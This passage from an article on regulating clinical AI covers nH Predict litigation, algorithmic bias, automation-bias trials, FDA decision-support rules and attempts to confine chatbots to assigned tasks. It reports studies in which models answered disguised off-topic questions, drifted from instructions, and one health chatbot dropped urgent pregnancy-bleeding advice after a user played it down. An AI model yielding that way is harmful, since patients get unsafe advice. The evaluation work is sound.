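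UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the process as follows. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses nH Predict to plan the patient's discharge and to help choose when to check whether the stay is still medically necessary. At each check, the coordinator collects records from the facility and can then approve more days but can't deny them. If the case for continuing the stay is unclear, it goes to one of about 122 physicians, who applies Medicare's criteria without relying on the prediction.

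Even on this account, the program affects care. If nH Predict estimates a stay of 17 days instead of 30, the coordinator may schedule a review sooner, which could lead to an earlier denial of coverage. An earlier review isn't necessarily wrong, since patients who have recovered shouldn't stay in a facility because nobody checked. But an error in the estimate can affect a patient's care even if no doctor sees the estimate.

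naviHealth's coordinators may also have had a reason to follow the program's prediction, whatever the official procedure allowed. Potter, a former insurance executive and longtime critic of the industry, cites STAT's reporting on internal documents. According to those documents, naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the program projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

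News reports and social media posts often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. These figures don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so 90% almost certainly overstates the error rate, but with so few appeals, the process corrects very little.

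The 90% may not be unusual. According to Potter, Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests for prior authorization (approval before the patient gets the care) in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. Many of those denials presumably involved no AI.

A Senate investigation in 2024 found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). But the company brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to nH Predict alone.

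The court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving contract claim alleges that UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment, but not the source code. The court postponed deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

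The plaintiffs' main theory of damages is that customers overpaid for their insurance, according to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) sets a deadline of December 31, 2026, for them to seek class certification, and the case should be ready for trial around December 2027. By then more than five years will have passed since Lokken's injury. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit. Cigna is being sued over a different system, which allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one per second.

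### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

In the cases so far, the software made a mistake or someone relied on it too much. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found harm from a program that did its assigned task well.

Health systems used this commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for programs that offer extra help, such as more contact with nurses. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. A hospital in the study automatically considered patients for its program if their predicted cost was above the 97th percentile. Cost seems a reasonable stand-in for need because sick people use more care.

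But at the same level of illness, the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm learned this pattern without using race as an input. As a result, a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

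The algorithm predicted costs about equally accurately for both groups, so a test of its stated task would have found little wrong. The harm came from using predicted costs to decide who needed care. This makes it harder to defend the premise that regulators can sort tasks by their stakes in advance, because Congress's list of administrative functions includes both predicting costs from claims and population health management.

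Doctors could review the algorithm's suggestions before enrolling anyone, but they corrected only a small part of the disparity. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, the measured bias fell by 84%. Somebody had to compare the scores with patients' actual health to discover the problem, but device law didn't require that comparison.

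### How rare errors add up

A simple formula shows how much harm low-stakes software could do:

harm = uses × error rate × share of errors uncaught × share of uncaught errors causing harm

The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Note-taking tool | Diagnostic tool |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of errors uncaught | 20% | 50% |
| Share of uncaught errors causing harm | 1% | 20% |
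| Patients harmed | 40 | 20 |

Each use of the diagnostic tool is 50 times as dangerous as a use of the note-taking tool, but the note-taking tool harms twice as many patients because clinics use it 100 times as often. A regulator that reviewed only the diagnostic tool would miss two-thirds of the harm.

Some of these inputs can be compared with real data. A million notes is plausible, since Afshar and Baumann reported 208,447 scribe-drafted notes at their health system alone. The most relevant error rate is Taylor and colleagues' 5.3%, because it counts only drafts with potentially serious errors. Using it instead of the invented 2% raises the total from 40 to 106. The last input should probably rise too, since serious errors are more likely to hurt someone.

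There is much less evidence about how many errors go uncaught. At Davis, doctors left 143 of 960 drafts (14.9%) unedited, and the median draft had 9% of its words changed. These figures don't measure uncaught errors, because a perfect draft needs no editing and a doctor can rewrite half a note while missing a wrong dose. If doctors missed errors in notes as often as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed them in messages, the total uncaught would be about 350. But those physicians were reading about patients they had never met, which makes errors harder to notice.

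None of these studies measured the share of uncaught errors that cause harm. The UCLA physicians used scribes in roughly 15,000 visits and reported one mild adverse event. That is little reassurance, because at the invented rate of 40 harms per million notes, 15,000 visits would produce only 0.6 harms on average. To tell whether 40 is too high or too low, a trial would have to be far larger and follow patients long enough for someone to act on the note.

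The formula also leaves out the kind of harm that Obermeyer and colleagues found. The algorithm they studied had a low error rate if an error means failing at the stated task, so the formula would predict almost no harm.

### Human notes and human decisions

The evidence above covers the harm software causes but not the harm it might prevent. Notes written by people also contain mistakes. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 22,889 patients who had read their doctors' notes, conducted before ambient scribes were common. About 21% reported a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious, which is about 9% of all the patients surveyed. This can't be compared directly with the 5.3% at Davis, because the patients were judging finished notes, often several of them, while the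 doctors at Davis were judging single drafts.

Other comparisons also favor the software, or at least don't count against it. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and other health care, reports that AI-written letters scored higher than manually written ones, but warns that omissions and inventions can be serious enough to change a patient's treatment. In intensive care, *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* notes that omissions are already particularly common in existing documentation. The Mass General Research Institute's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* (2026) reports that in a review of more than 198,000 emergency visits, human scribes saved about 3.3 minutes per note and AI scribes saved 1.6. But human scribes are expensive. After adopting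 AI, Wisconsin cut the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe from 250 to 35, and its costs fell by $4.4 million.

Suppose the hypothetical scribe harms 40 patients per million. If doctors' own notes harmed 60, using the scribe would prevent 20 harms per million, but if their notes harmed 20, it would add 20. Nobody has the data to say which figure is closer to the truth, so the arguments that scribes are dangerous and that they make care safer both depend on an unknown rate of harm from doctors' own notes.

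The errors may also be distributed differently, because a bad software update can affect every clinic that uses the product on the same day, while a careless doctor affects only that doctor's patients. Afshar and Baumann pointed out that the vendor can change their scribe without notice, so the version they tested in week 2 might not have been the same in week 15. Their health system now checks every two weeks for sudden shifts in how clinicians use the scribe and how long their documentation takes, and investigates any it finds. These checks could miss an update that made notes less accurate without changing how clinicians worked.

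## Does a clinician's review keep decision support safe?

Congress exempted some clinical decision support from medical device law on the assumption that a clinician can check it. The fourth criterion for the exemption requires the maker to intend this kind of review. The review protects a patient from a wrong recommendation only if the software shows its reasons and the clinician has the time and knowledge to check them, and does so.

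Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic and links to the guideline it used. The guideline calls for half the dose in patients with poor kidney function, but the program didn't account for this. Any doctor could find the mistake in five minutes by opening the link, but the patient still gets the wrong dose if the doctor doesn't open it.

A regulator can require a maker to display the reasons for a recommendation and can check the screen to confirm that they appear. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026*, FDA made this requirement easier to meet in January 2026 by accepting a summary of the software's general approach at a level of detail that suits its users. Clinicians' ability to check the reasons depends partly on the clinic and the case, and nobody can confirm before a product goes on sale that clinicians will check them. Because the criterion concerns the maker's intent, software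 could meet it even if most users accepted every recommendation.

The EU's AI Act has a similar limit. Khan and Saeed describe its human oversight duty as requiring mechanisms that let clinicians understand, question and override the software, but clinicians can leave those mechanisms unused.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers in Pakistan tested how physicians respond when a language model gives them wrong recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the randomized trial, which ran from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations.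 For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

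The effect of a wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points, because the second group received good advice on three of its six cases. If the two groups did equally well on those three, they differed by about 28 points on the others. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may reflect a lack of good advice rather than trust in bad advice. A physician who spotted a bad recommendation and ignored it would still have lacked the help that the other group received.

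*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a Spanish experiment with a better comparison for this purpose. Thirteen family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. In randomly selected cases, they saw an assistant built on GPT-4o that listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons. In the other cases, the assistant ran in the background, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestions.

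| | AI visible (140 consultations) | AI hidden (120 consultations) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among the doctor's top three | 75% | 65% |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched a correct AI suggestion | 52% | 39% |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched a wrong AI suggestion | 21% | 16% |
| The same, counting only cases where the AI was wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Doctors who saw the AI's wrong suggestions made the same mistake 29 out of 51 times. Some of those errors would probably have happened without the AI, because doctors who couldn't see the suggestions made the same mistake 40% of the time, presumably because people often get the same cases wrong as a model does. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 37, so seeing the suggestions could have had a large effect or none.

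The assistant helped overall because doctors adopted more of its correct suggestions than its wrong ones. In an exploratory analysis, however, accuracy rose by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and fell by about 8 in the easiest. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so the average benefit in an ordinary clinic could be smaller. The doctors also had no other reference sources in either condition, and at least one author is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer.

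Older experiments with other kinds of AI found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. It seems safe to conclude that clinicians often fail to catch wrong advice, though the size of the effect with language models is uncertain.

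### Do explanations help clinicians catch mistakes?

The fourth criterion would be more reassuring if seeing the software's reasons helped clinicians reject bad advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the other three received advice from GPT-4 in different formats.

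| Format of the advice | Accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points higher (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 2.5 points higher (could be chance) | 63% to 80% for the first on the list |
| Step-by-step explanation | 12.2 points higher | 30% |

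The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right. Step-by-step explanations produced the best results, which supports Congress's approach. Whenever the model gave a wrong diagnosis in that format, its explanation was also wrong, so the radiologists had a visible mistake to catch. They rejected these wrong diagnoses about 70% of the time.

Radiologists who saw a list of options were the most likely to give the AI's leading diagnosis when it was wrong, even though a list is supposed to leave the clinician room to choose. This is awkward for FDA, which interprets the third criterion as favoring a list over a single answer. The finding is tentative because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and the cases it got wrong weren't always the same. When the researchers kept only cases where every format was equally right or wrong, the advantage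 of step-by-step explanations was no longer significant, although this also removed cases where the advice had made more difference. FDA would treat software that reads scans as a device anyway, so the experiment is evidence about how people respond to formats, not about an exempt product.

*From model failure to system harm* cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. Image-based explanations didn't significantly protect them. So regulators who require software to show its reasons can't assume that every kind of explanation works.

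### Can doctors learn which software to distrust?

A doctor who misses a mistake on the screen might still notice later that patients aren't responding as the software predicted. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with an invented disease and drug. In their first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labeled as either highly or barely sensitive to the drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients with either label recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

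The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether the patient recovered. They gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterward, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating for both was 50. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not realize this.

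These physicians saw only the label and the outcome, while a doctor in practice would know the patient's history and could ask a colleague. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports that the effect may be weaker in specialties where doctors constantly adjust treatment. But feedback in real clinics is slower and less clear, and a doctor may never find out what happened to one patient, let alone see 60 similar patients in a row.

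### Doctors who don't follow the AI

In some studies, clinicians seem to have kept their own judgment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial with real patients. To check whether physicians were adopting the chatbot's assessments, the researchers tried to distinguish their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, and could do little better than guess. They also found no significant differences between the two groups in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

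This is better evidence about ordinary practice than an experiment with planted errors, and it suggests that copying isn't inevitable. But it is weaker evidence that review catches mistakes, because the notes as a whole could look the same even if physicians copied a few wrong assessments among many good ones.

Clinicians can also reject correct advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. The median scores were 76% and 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it probably did not use much of what it offered. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies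 on the topic find that people override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that highly trained experts do this most.

Review adds safety without giving up the software's benefit only if doctors are more skeptical when the software is wrong. A doctor who distrusts all of its advice avoids its mistakes but gets no benefit from it, while one who trusts all of it gets the benefit but also accepts the mistakes. The Spanish doctors and the American radiologists were somewhat more skeptical when the software was wrong.

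### OpenEvidence

Most of these experiments gave doctors a fixed set of cases. OpenEvidence is a much broader tool that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Stenlund (2026) reports in *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* that two-thirds of American doctors use it, and that the company behind it, founded in 2022, recently reached a valuation of $15 billion.

In October 2026, researchers published a study of its use by 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. It also reports that clinicians submitted 270 million queries over that period. About 52% of these, or roughly 140 million, concerned clinical decisions.

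OpenEvidence does well at showing the basis for its answers. Each answer comes with a linked list of references, according to the product review *OpenEvidence*. Pennic (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* that the company added a feature in July 2026 to grade the quality of the studies behind an answer. A doctor who wants to check an answer has a better starting point than with an ordinary chatbot.

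Its legal status is still unclear. Hardian Health couldn't say whether such products are medical devices, exempt decision support or neither, because users can type in almost anything. If a doctor enters a patient's symptoms and test results and gets back one diagnosis when others are plausible, the software may fail the third criterion. If the patient is deteriorating at the time, it may also fail the fourth. The software's maker can verify that its users are health professionals, but it can't know in advance what they will ask.

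Clinicians also tend to use decision support where checking is hard. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's own field, according to a French-language article about the study, *OpenEvidence* (2026). *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to software more as its output gets harder to verify. A cardiologist who asks about a skin disease can open every reference and still not notice that a study's patients differ from their own. An editorial published with the study warned that a citation doesn't guarantee that the software interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

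But doctors may also benefit most from help with questions outside their field. In the Spanish experiment, the doctors who did worst without AI gained about 35 points from it, while the best showed no clear gain. This result was also exploratory, but if it holds up, the doctors who benefit most from decision support may often be the ones least able to check it.

There is little evidence on how often OpenEvidence is wrong. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries searched for ten common conditions on which the literature is good, and rated about 88% of the searches completely or almost entirely accurate. The October study didn't measure accuracy or effects on patients. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the publisher of the journal licenses content to the company.

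### Consumer chatbots at work

Clinicians also use chatbots that nobody designed or approved for their work, a practice sometimes called "shadow AI." Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, cite a survey across 21 countries in which 76.2% of health professionals had used ChatGPT. In a separate survey of 2,206 clinicians in 109 countries, only 29% thought their institution governed AI well.

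*Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of US physicians use AI daily, and that they increasingly use it for clinical decisions as well as paperwork. In an American Medical Association survey, described in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, the most common use was summarizing research and standards of care. Digital Health Insights reports that 39% of doctors use AI this way and 17% use it to help with diagnosis. These figures appear to combine consumer chatbots with products made for medicine, so they don't show how many doctors type a patient's case into ChatGPT.

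The exemption's protections may not apply when clinicians use chatbots to guide decisions. Gary Weissman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI, a health policy institute there, that most language models carry disclaimers against guiding clinical decisions, but clinicians use them that way. If a maker doesn't intend its chatbot for clinical decisions, it doesn't need to meet the four criteria, so it has no legal reason under them to show a doctor the basis for an answer.

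Doctors tend to be confident that they remain in charge. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a set of interviews with trainee general practitioners in Germany, most participants said the decision stays with the physician. One said of an AI answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Most had seen a model invent or contradict something, so their caution had some basis in experience. Still, three admitted to a case where a model's output had nearly swayed them, and any who were swayed without noticing couldn't have reported it.

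### Informing a decision and driving it

The FDA and European regulators distinguish between software that helps a clinician decide and software that in effect decides. In the FDA's wording, exempt software may "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision but may not "replace or direct" the clinician's judgment. European guidance uses the terms "inform" and "drive." Regulators classify a product mainly by its purpose and output, but the difference can also depend on what the clinician does. A list of diagnoses meant to inform a decision drives it instead when a tired doctor accepts the first item without comparing the list with the patient's history.

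The Spanish experiment suggests a way to measure this. Take cases where the software is wrong, and subtract the share of clinicians who make the same mistake without seeing its advice from the share who make it after seeing the advice:

influence of wrong advice = error rate with advice − error rate without it

The result was about 17 points in Spain, with wide uncertainty. A product that only informs clinicians should score close to zero, because they would notice when its advice didn't fit the patient. A high score would mean that the product drives decisions, even if its label includes an instruction for doctors to use their own judgment.

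There are good objections to basing the law on such a number. It would vary between hospitals and could change as doctors got used to the software. A company can't calculate it for a product nobody has used, though it knows the product's stated purpose from the start. Under the statute, device status also depends on what the maker intended, so a high number alone wouldn't make the software a device. But FDA can consider actual use of a product as evidence of intent, as it did with WHOOP's blood pressure feature.

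FDA looks for conditions in which review is likely to fail. Under the fourth criterion, it considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, and it associates urgency with automation bias, according to the National Law Review. These signs are useful because FDA and the maker can assess them before anyone uses the product. For example, a program that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours is obviously for urgent decisions, regardless of who uses it.

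Critics doubt the evidence behind this approach. The law firm Cooley points out in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article, published by an aeronautics institute. Weissman said that "time-critical emergency" and understanding the basis for a recommendation both lack clear definitions, and that researchers need to test them in real settings.

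The experiments since then support FDA's general worry better than its choice of warning signs. Wrong advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had more than 12 minutes per case. In Spain, the AI seemed to help less when a doctor had handled more cases in the previous two hours. This fits FDA's view but could be chance. As for automation, the radiologists were more likely to repeat a wrong diagnosis from a list of five than one the model gave as its only answer.

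The FDA's signs would also miss much of how doctors use OpenEvidence. A family doctor with ten free minutes to look up an unfamiliar cancer drug is not in a hurry, and the software only answers a question. The doctor can read every source but may not know enough about cancer treatment to notice a wrong answer.

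## Can a general-purpose model be held to its assigned task?

A clinician reviews advice the software has already given, but a developer can also try to stop the software from giving certain advice at all. For example, a developer might try to ensure that a scheduling assistant never tells a patient whether chest pain can wait. Task scoping depends on such limits because it assumes that the product stays within its task.

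### A test with FDA's criteria

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 could advise a clinician without acting as a medical device. In each scenario, a simulated clinician entered patient information, asked for advice, and asked again as the situation changed. The prompts included one or more examples of answers that would keep software outside the device definition under FDA's guidance. Weissman told Penn LDI that the team ran every combination of inputs five times because a model's answers vary.

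Both models gave device-like advice in a broad range of clinical settings, and adding more examples to the prompt didn't prevent it. The problem was worst in time-critical emergencies. Such advice was also easy to induce.

FDA's rule on urgent decisions probably explains part of this. If a clinician asks about a patient who seems to be in cardiac arrest, a model can satisfy FDA only by withholding the specific, immediate advice the clinician wants. Under the 2026 guidance, FDA might leave some of the non-urgent answers alone, but not the urgent ones.

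The study is good evidence that the problem exists, but it tested GPT-4 and Llama-3, which are several generations old, so it can't show how often the problem occurs in current models.

*From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on legal liability for AI misdiagnosis, argues that a language model's explanation of its recommendation is also generated text and may not reflect how the model arrived at it. On this view, no instruction could make a generative model meet the fourth criterion, independent review. FDA reads the criterion less strictly. A doctor who follows a link to a guideline can check whether the recommendation is sound without knowing what happened inside the model.

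### What instructions can do

The easiest way to confine a model to a task is with a system prompt, which is text from the developer that the model receives before the user's first message. It might list the tasks the model should do and the topics it should refuse. The model predicts a response from the developer's text and the user's text together, so the system prompt can make some answers less likely but can't make them impossible.

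Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well this works. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants with narrow jobs, including one for medical scheduling. They then asked each assistant questions about its own job, along with exam questions from unrelated subjects. They also reworded the exam questions to look as if they belonged to the assistant's job. These are the English results for some of the models:

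| Model | Answered on-topic questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best models of 2025 came close to staying on topic, and today's best models probably do better. Weaker models' results still matter, because a company that sells an appointment assistant has little reason to pay for the strongest model. The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. Llama-3.3 refused 18% of the plain off-topic questions when its prompt had one paragraph and 85% when it had six, but only 71% when it had all eight.

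One failure could also lead to more. When Llama-3.3 was acting as a human resources assistant, it refused 69% of disguised questions at the start of a conversation, but only 3% after it had answered one.

An astronomy exam question is clearly outside a scheduling assistant's job, but a real request may be only partly outside it. For example, a patient might write, "Can I move Thursday's appointment to next week? My incision has started to smell." The assistant should handle the first sentence, and a clinician should see the second. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for health assistants, warns graders about such mixed requests, giving the example of a prescription refill request that mentions a worrying symptom.

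Mixed requests are common, and models handle them much worse than simple ones. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 cases from chatbots in actual use and found that 47.6% involved more than one of the organization's rules. They then wrote 900 test requests for chatbots at 30 invented companies. Each request required the chatbot to follow at least two rules in one answer. In one, a customer with diabetes asks about lunch options, and the chatbot is allowed to describe the products but not to give personal medical advice.

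Five models made errors on 2% to 4% of requests when a single rule applied. On requests that combined rules, the error rate rose to between 16% and 49%, with GPT-5.5 doing best. In most of these failures, the chatbot either provided what it should or withheld what it should, but not both. The researchers chose combinations that were likely to cause trouble, so these rates are probably higher than a clinic would see. But they suggest that a developer who tests each rule separately will greatly overestimate how well a chatbot follows them together.

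### Long conversations

Most of these tests used one question and one answer. Over a longer conversation, a model can drift from its instructions. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment that found substantial drift within eight rounds. One hypothesis is that the system prompt has less influence as it becomes a smaller part of the text the model processes.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models an instruction at the start of a conversation and checked whether they still followed it 50 turns later. With a single instruction, average accuracy fell by 26% from the first turn to the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12%. The instructions were about form and style, such as avoiding pronouns, so the results are an imperfect guide to whether a model would keep refusing medical questions.

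Drift isn't inevitable. *IHBench* (2026) tested voice assistants that guide callers through a fixed procedure. Performance got worse as the call went on for 24 of 26 model configurations, but two OpenAI models showed no decline. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levels off, and that reminding the model of its goal reduces drift. A developer can automate such reminders, but each one is still an instruction the model might not follow.

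The most relevant evidence comes from tests of three health chatbots on WhatsApp. One answers teachers' and parents' questions about children's hearing in South Africa, another coaches women with diabetes in Kenya, and a third screens people in India for a breathing program. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested them with simulated users modeled on the chatbots' real users. Several of the researchers work for the organizations behind the chatbots or for the company that developed the test.

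In the first round, the South African chatbot handled its scope correctly in 84% of scenarios when it ran on ChatGPT and 74% when it ran on MedGemma, a model with medical training. After three rounds of testing and correction, the scores rose to 100% and 97%, though they aren't strictly comparable because the researchers added scenarios along the way. Still, the results show that, with enough work, a developer can get a chatbot to decline questions about skin rashes and keep answering questions about ears.

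The chatbots had more trouble when users played down their symptoms. In one simulation, a woman 18 weeks pregnant reported vaginal bleeding, and the Kenyan chatbot correctly treated it as urgent. She then suggested the bleeding was just from sex and said it had stopped. The chatbot replied that light spotting that stops quickly is usually not a problem, though she had given it no medical reason to change its advice. The chatbot maintained its emergency advice in only two of nine such scenarios at first, and in all nine after the researchers made corrections.

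Better instructions were not enough to fix this, because some of the failures came from the software around the model and would not have shown up in tests of the model alone. In one simulation, the chatbot flagged a new mother's blood pressure as an urgent concern, and the software closed the session when she sent a polite reply. In another, the software referred a user's case to a clinician and returned her to the main menu. Her next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, reached neither the chatbot nor a person.

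### Topic filters

A developer can add a separate program that labels each message as on-topic or off-topic and blocks the off-topic ones. An input filter checks what the user wrote, and an output filter checks the model's answer, which helps when an innocent question gets a clinical reply. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) describes one way to build such a filter before a product has any users. The developer describes the task, has a language model write many on-topic and off-topic messages, and trains a classifier on them.

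A filter works even when the main model ignores its instructions. But it can miss clinical chats and block others by mistake, and small error rates can produce many mistakes. Suppose an administrative assistant handles a million chats a day, and 2% of them are clinical. If its filter catches 95% of the clinical chats and wrongly blocks 2% of the others, it will miss 1,000 clinical chats a day and wrongly block 19,600 others.

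- Of the 20,000 clinical chats, the filter catches 19,000 and misses 1,000.
- Of the 980,000 other chats, it blocks 19,600.

More than half of the chats the filter blocks are legitimate, because there are 49 legitimate chats for every clinical one. A stricter filter would miss fewer clinical questions but turn away more people who only want to cancel an appointment.

Real filters can be better or worse than this. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that missed 6 of 369 prohibited requests and wrongly blocked 1 of 238 acceptable ones. However, that filter detects unsafe requests and was tested on the kind of data it was built for. *Fence* (2026) describes a filter for off-topic questions, which is closer to what an administrative assistant needs. On 200 queries from real users, 46 of which were off-topic, it was right 76% of the time.

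That is worse than it sounds, since a filter that never blocked anything would have been right 77% of the time. The filter was more useful than that, because it did catch some off-topic queries. Its reported scores imply that it caught about half of them and wrongly blocked roughly 15% of the rest. If these error rates held for the million chats, the daily results would be:

| Error rates | Clinical chats missed | Other chats wrongly blocked |
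|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1,000 | 19,600 |
| *COGNIT-Guard* | About 330 | About 4,100 |
| *Fence* | About 10,000 | About 150,000 |

On this evidence, the 95% in the invented example is optimistic for a topic filter. Topic may be harder to judge than danger because the boundary is less clear. For example, people could reasonably disagree about whether the message about the incision is a scheduling request.

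A clinical chat that the filter misses won't necessarily hurt anyone, because the main model may refuse to answer or may give a good answer. If the model refuses 95% of clinical questions, and its failures are independent of the filter's, it would answer only 50 of the 1,000 that got past the filter. Independence is unlikely, though, because the model will often mistake the same clinical questions for scheduling as the filter did.

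The number of failures can also matter legally. According to *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026), an occasional answer outside a chatbot's stated purpose doesn't make it a medical device in the EU, but repeated ones can lead a regulator to reassess it. For an assistant that handles a million chats a day, a thousand clinical answers would be only 0.1% of the total. It isn't clear whether a regulator would call that occasional.

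### Limiting what the software can produce

Instructions and filters leave the model able to write anything. Other methods restrict its possible outputs, which allows stronger guarantees but makes the product less flexible.

The most restrictive option is a script. The software matches a user's message to a branch of a decision tree and replies with text that someone wrote in advance. Marsfeldt and colleagues point out that clinicians can review every possible reply before launch. But the developer has to anticipate the many ways people might phrase a question.

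Retrieval-augmented generation is a compromise in which software searches a collection of approved documents and a language model may then summarize or rephrase what it finds. A reviewer can trace each answer to its source. Prof. Valmed, a chatbot that uses this method to support diagnosis and treatment decisions, was the first to get class IIb certification in the EU. Marsfeldt and colleagues knew of no purely generative chatbot that regulators had certified as a medical device.

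If the software displays approved passages word for word, the developer can guarantee that users see only approved text. The guarantee is weaker if a model rewrites the passages, because the model could introduce a mistake. Neither version guarantees that the passage suits the user, and an accurate paragraph about tension headaches is dangerous for someone having a stroke.

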